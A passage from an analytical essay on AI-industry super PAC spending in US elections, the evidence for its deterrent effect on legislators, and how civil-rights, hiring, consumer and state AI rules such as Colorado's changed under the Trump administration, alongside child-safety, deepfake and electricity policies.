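If the money was meant to change who sits in Congress, there is a strong case that it failed. Bores's replacement agrees with him, Graham lost, and Democrats who are less friendly to preemption will control both chambers. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He had little reason to belittle a campaign that OpenAI's president had helped fund.

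But a super PAC can influence legislators without defeating many of them. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians" that legislators who push AI rules without the industry's input can expect attacks or, from Public First, support. Bores made a similar argument in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), writing that his race would show other politicians whether anyone could restrain AI. Sledge suggested a less visible aim of making a few friends in safe seats, since a handful of members can often block a bill even if they are too few to pass one.

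Opposition spending deters legislators only if they believe it will come and will hurt them. Public First weakens that threat because it may defend a legislator who writes a strong AI bill. Bores faced $8.2 million in opposition spending and received nearly $19 million in support. Legislators may still prefer to avoid such a fight, but his Manhattan race was a less one-sided warning to them than the 2024 race in Ohio.

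Several politicians were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had faced White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PAC money, won a seat in the state senate and said he would keep working on AI policy. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to the Semafor report that Merchant quotes. So many candidates would not have done this if they thought the industry's money could easily end their careers.

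The people most likely to be deterred are harder to identify, because they would never introduce the bill or would quietly weaken it. Hochul softened the RAISE Act four months after Leading the Future started, but there is no public evidence that fear of the network influenced her. The timing would fit deterrence, but she was also bringing the law closer to California's. Congress's inaction on AI does not show deterrence either, since it began before the network existed.

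Direct evidence would be an email or interview in which a legislator or aide said at the time that the super PAC was a reason for dropping a provision. An account given years later by someone who had since changed sides or lost a seat would be weaker evidence.

Researchers could also compare state legislators who plan to run for Congress, who have more to fear from a federal super PAC, with similar colleagues who do not. If the threat worked, those planning to run should have introduced fewer or weaker AI bills after August 2025 than their earlier records would suggest. To help rule out a general loss of interest in regulation, researchers could check the same legislators' bills on another subject that technology companies dislike but on which no super PAC was threatening them. The total number of AI bills would not show whether the threat worked, because it may keep rising even if some legislators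 are deterred.

Changes of position in Congress would be better evidence of the money's influence than votes alone, since a member who has always favoured preemption and receives help from Leading the Future has not been bought or frightened into that view. The evidence would be stronger if members who opposed preemption came to support it after the network threatened them, while similar members whom it left alone did not. Even then, someone would have to check whether Trump, party leaders or a better bill had persuaded them.

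Deterrence of individual legislators is plausible but unproven, and the 2026 results probably weakened it. White argues that Fairshake's influence in Congress rested largely on fear and that its losses have reduced it. Leading the Future had less to lose, because it had never defeated a sitting member of Congress. It has just over $20 million left to spend.

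## Which policy concerns lost ground, and to whom

When the Trump administration returned to safety testing in 2026, it did not bring back Biden's policies on discrimination, workplace monitoring or public benefits. Some critics blame companies that wanted fewer rules. Others think warnings about human extinction had already drawn attention away from harms people were suffering.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, says these companies claimed to support regulation in 2023 and stopped once political power moved towards deregulation. Sam Altman told a congressional hearing that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. AI Now also accuses Trump of removing officials who enforced existing law against dominant companies, including Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission.

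AI Now argues that fears of future catastrophe often drew attention away from the harms companies were already causing, so officials neglected both new laws and the enforcement of existing ones. It adds that these fears brought government closer to industry. Most safety work was voluntary, and companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI helped set the standards.

If industry pressure drove the change, the policies that disappeared should be ones that cost companies money, whereas if fear of catastrophe drove it, policies on present harms should have weakened while safety policy grew.

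### Discrimination in hiring

In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, published guidance on how that law applies when employers use AI to hire, promote or dismiss people. The commission took it down on 27 January 2025, a week after Trump's inauguration, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). Cullen (2025) reported in *EEOC Scrubs Info On LGBTQ Bias, AI, Diversity From Website* that the commission also removed material on protections for LGBTQ workers and a report on unequal opportunity at about the same time.

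The EEOC said it was responding to the repeal of Biden's orders on AI and wanted its documents to agree with Trump's order of that month, according to TechTarget. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reported that the AI pages were still missing in March 2026. By then four states had passed their own laws on AI in employment.

Removing guidance does not change a statute, so a rejected applicant can still sue. Derek Mobley, who describes himself as Black, disabled and over 40, is suing the software company Workday, alleging that its algorithm repeatedly rejected him for jobs. The EEOC earlier filed a brief supporting his case, arguing that discrimination law covers such systems.

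Trump later made that kind of help much less likely by ordering agencies to stop pursuing claims of "disparate impact", in which a rule looks neutral but shuts out one group far more than others. Complaints about hiring software often depend on this idea, because a program can screen out older or disabled applicants without anyone intending it. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the commission cannot both bring such claims and obey the order. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, promised to "fully and robustly comply" with it.

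Labour enforcement weakened in a similar way. Trump dismissed members of the EEOC and of the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to organise. In February 2025, both bodies had too few members left to use some of their main enforcement powers (Foley & Lardner, 2025).

### The government's own use of AI

The rules for federal agencies changed less. Under Biden, the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set minimum safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. It also told agencies to report any risk of "inequitable outcomes", put officials responsible for equity on their AI governance boards, and consider using AI against problems such as hunger and climate change.

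In April 2025, Trump's Office of Management and Budget replaced those rules with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new rules merged the categories for rights and safety into one, "high-impact" AI, which ML Strategies (2025) says includes systems that decide on education, housing, insurance, credit and jobs. According to the law firm Hunton, agencies must offer a remedy or appeal to people affected by such decisions, and must stop using systems that do not meet the minimum requirements. Agencies must also publish a justification whenever they waive a safeguard.

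The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that the emphasis on environmental effects and algorithmic bias was gone. Agencies must still "mitigate any unlawful discrimination", but the word "unlawful" matters more now that the president has ordered them to stop pursuing disparate impact.

AI Now says the new rules do little to hold anyone accountable, while Brookings sees them as largely a continuation of Biden's. The text of the rules better supports Brookings, because it keeps most of the safeguards and the officials responsible for them. The rules may work differently in practice. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies now have to build more of the oversight themselves, and that those with little money may struggle. Some of these agencies use AI in ways that particularly affect poor people.

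### The risk framework and consumer enforcement

Under a heading about free speech and American values, the action plan instructs NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (quoted by the law firm Goodwin, 2025) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use to find and reduce problems with AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

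This change would save companies very little, since the framework was voluntary. It mattered more because it signaled to agencies and companies which harms the government still wanted them to look for.

Consumer protection took on a different purpose at the FTC. In December 2025, Trump ordered the commission to write a policy statement on AI. In its proposed statement of July 2026, the FTC (2026) said AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distorted their systems' answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

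The proposal could discourage companies from correcting bias. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) advises developers to be ready to show that they changed a model's answers for legitimate, disclosed reasons. A developer who adjusts a lending model because it treats women worse than men might therefore have to defend the change to the FTC, which is responsible for protecting consumers.

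Competition policy partly survived. AI Now acknowledges that the administration continued the Justice Department's case against Google and took the FTC's case against Meta to trial. But it thinks these cases were meant to punish censorship by large platforms and would not reduce the AI industry's market power. Under Biden, FTC staff had investigated partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

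### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

In 2024, Colorado passed the broadest state law against discrimination by AI. It covered systems that made, or substantially helped make, important decisions about people, such as whether they got a job, a mortgage or a university place. Colorado repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect.

| | Law of 2024 | Replacement of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
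| Discrimination | A new duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" | Existing state discrimination law applies |
| Before using a system | A written risk policy, an impact assessment and notice to the consumer | Notice to the consumer |
| After a decision | An explanation, and a chance to correct personal data | After an adverse decision, a right to request and correct data and to have a human review the decision |
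| Enforcement | State attorney general only | State attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
| Start date | First 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The replacement law keeps useful rights for people who lose a job or a loan, and it covers some simple scoring software that the old law might have missed. But companies no longer have to check for discrimination before they use a system. Applicants can ask a human to review their own rejection, but they are unlikely to notice that a program rejects a whole group too often.

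Industry opposition to Colorado's AI law came well before federal pressure. Many technology companies feared the law would drive businesses out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025, and in August they postponed the law. A group of company representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts then negotiated a replacement. According to the privacy group EPIC, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had supported the proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws.

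The federal government did not go to court against Colorado's law until 24 April 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) moved to intervene in a suit that Elon Musk's xAI had filed on 9 April. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The law required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups, which the department said would force them to take race and sex into account. It also exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past injustice.

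Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the department's civil rights division, said such laws made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Her colleague Brett Shumate argued on economic grounds that success in the AI race depends on removing barriers. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought this was the first time the government had tried to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's December order.

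Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the state's AI law until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request to block it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026). Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit may have sped up the repeal, but the state was already looking for a way to weaken the law.

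The FTC wrote in July that the new version still raised "many of the same concerns". Tech Policy Press objects that even the original version did not expressly require anyone to build ideological bias into a model.

### Which changes companies had asked for

Colorado offers the best evidence for the claim about industry influence. Companies campaigned against the state's AI law, one sued, and the state removed many of the duties they disliked. The federal government then kept attacking the weaker law because of its views on discrimination, so its aims went beyond cutting companies' costs.

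The removal of the hiring guidance is much weaker evidence of industry influence. The EEOC cited Trump's orders when it took the guidance down, and it removed pages unrelated to AI at the same time. Employers and software companies may have welcomed the change, but Trump was attacking diversity policy throughout the government and would probably have targeted this guidance without their encouragement. The same is true of the references to diversity and climate change in a voluntary framework.

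Industry and ideology are harder to separate in the campaign against "woke" AI. Fortune (2025) reports that Trump's loudest supporters in the technology industry had long complained that chatbots have a liberal bias. They helped put the issue on his agenda, but they did not speak for every developer, and the resulting conditions on federal contracts created new work for AI companies.

Trump's campaign against diversity policy explains most of the federal losses on civil rights. Industry pressure explains more of what happened in the states. Texas limited discrimination claims to intentional discrimination, and Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill as "burdensome". Connecticut, however, passed new protections for workers.

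### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public

The argument that catastrophic risk is a distraction predates Trump's second term. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who study the social effects of AI, made it in *Scientific American* in 2023. They called for attention to the harm AI already causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype". That year, the editors of *Nature* also called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

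Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such warnings make people care less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments they ran with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans.

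Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, each group on a different topic: existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

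The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
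| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more convinced that AI could do harm now. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the distraction argument, and it just missed statistical significance after the correction. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

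This is good evidence against the idea that people stop caring about biased software once they hear about extinction risk. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because each participant read only five headlines. Participants also did not have to choose between the two kinds of risk when they gave the ratings in the table.

Warnings of extinction may affect the public too little to displace other worries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that such warnings had not produced lasting public campaigns. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, concern rose more when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

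### Public worry and officials' time

A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but officials more often have to choose between concerns because committees have limited hearings and agencies have limited staff. The people who allocate these resources may also listen to a few experts more than to the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore concludes that Hoes and Gilardi leave open what happens to regulators' attention, funding and expertise.

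The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible. This may have happened in Congress, where philanthropists worried about catastrophe paid for fellows in the offices that led on AI legislation. A civil-rights group without a fellow in those offices would have found it harder to explain its priorities. But no one has measured how much staff time moved from social and environmental harms to catastrophic risk.

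*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument step by step and finds several steps weak. For example, talk of existential risk and investment in AI grew together, but ChatGPT could have caused both. The paper accepts that technology executives can divert attention from present harms when they oppose regulation and propose to regulate themselves. That would be a reason to distrust their proposals, whichever risk they mention.

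Events in Washington do not fit a simple trade-off between extinction risk and present harms. Biden's order, issued at the height of public discussion about extinction, contained both the reporting duty for frontier models and the sections on discrimination. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris said in London that existential threats demanded action, and so did harms that "to many people, also feel existential". The budget office issued safeguards for people's rights in March 2024. AI Now itself calls Biden's order a bright spot.

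Both kinds of policy lost ground within a week of each other in January 2025. Frontier safety regained official attention more than a year later, so its return cannot have caused the losses. That return could still make the losses harder to reverse, because discrimination is not on the White House task force's list of subjects.

Risk advocates have sometimes worked directly against a present-harm concern. In November 2024 a coalition wrote to congressional leaders supporting a bill to speed up reviews of energy and mineral projects. AI Now describes the bill's supporters as fossil fuel companies and technology lobbyists, but the first organisation it names on the letter is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for AI safeguards. People worried about the environmental harm of rapid construction had reason to see that group as an opponent on this issue.

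### Child safety, deepfakes and electricity bills

Some concerns about AI's present harms, including child safety, did well under Trump. After child-safety groups helped defeat the moratorium, the White House made an exception for child protection when it asked Congress to override state AI laws.

Congress went further on intimate deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, sponsored by the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

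Minnesota then banned the tools themselves. From 1 August 2026, anyone who controls a website or app that lets users create such images with AI can face a penalty of up to $500,000. Legislators passed the ban by 197 votes to 1 across both chambers, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

xAI sued there too, arguing that the ban violates free speech and makes a company liable even if it tried to stop its users. The Justice Department was more careful than in Colorado. As Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports, it told the court that the ban went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry. It did not take a position on whether the judge should block the ban.

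On 4 September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI appealed. The ban remains in force, but the court has not decided whether it is constitutional.

On 4 March 2026, Trump got Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI to sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power generation for their data centres and to pay for the power lines and other equipment needed to deliver the electricity, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

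The pledge is voluntary, and Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* (2026) describes it as a substitute for new legal requirements. Trump had a political reason to want it, because he had promised voters cheaper electricity and not delivered it, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech firms sign Trump pledge* (2026) noted.

The concerns that fared better, children's safety, deepfakes and electricity bills, all had support from Republican officials. Cruz could sponsor a bill against deepfakes while trying to override other state AI laws, and Trump could ask companies to pay for power without giving up his support for data centres. Popularity alone does not explain why these concerns fared better, because protecting workers from AI was also very popular, yet the administration put no comparable pressure on employers.

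These harms were also easier to describe without ideas the administration rejected. A fake nude image has an identifiable victim, and a household can see its electricity bill rise. Showing that an algorithm discriminates usually requires comparing how it treats different groups, and the administration objected to using such comparisons as proof.

The difference is clearest in energy, because the same data centres raise bills and add to pollution. Trump asked companies to pledge to pay for their electricity, but his action plan removed climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. A company could keep that pledge by building a gas-fired power station, which would protect its neighbours' bills but increase its emissions.
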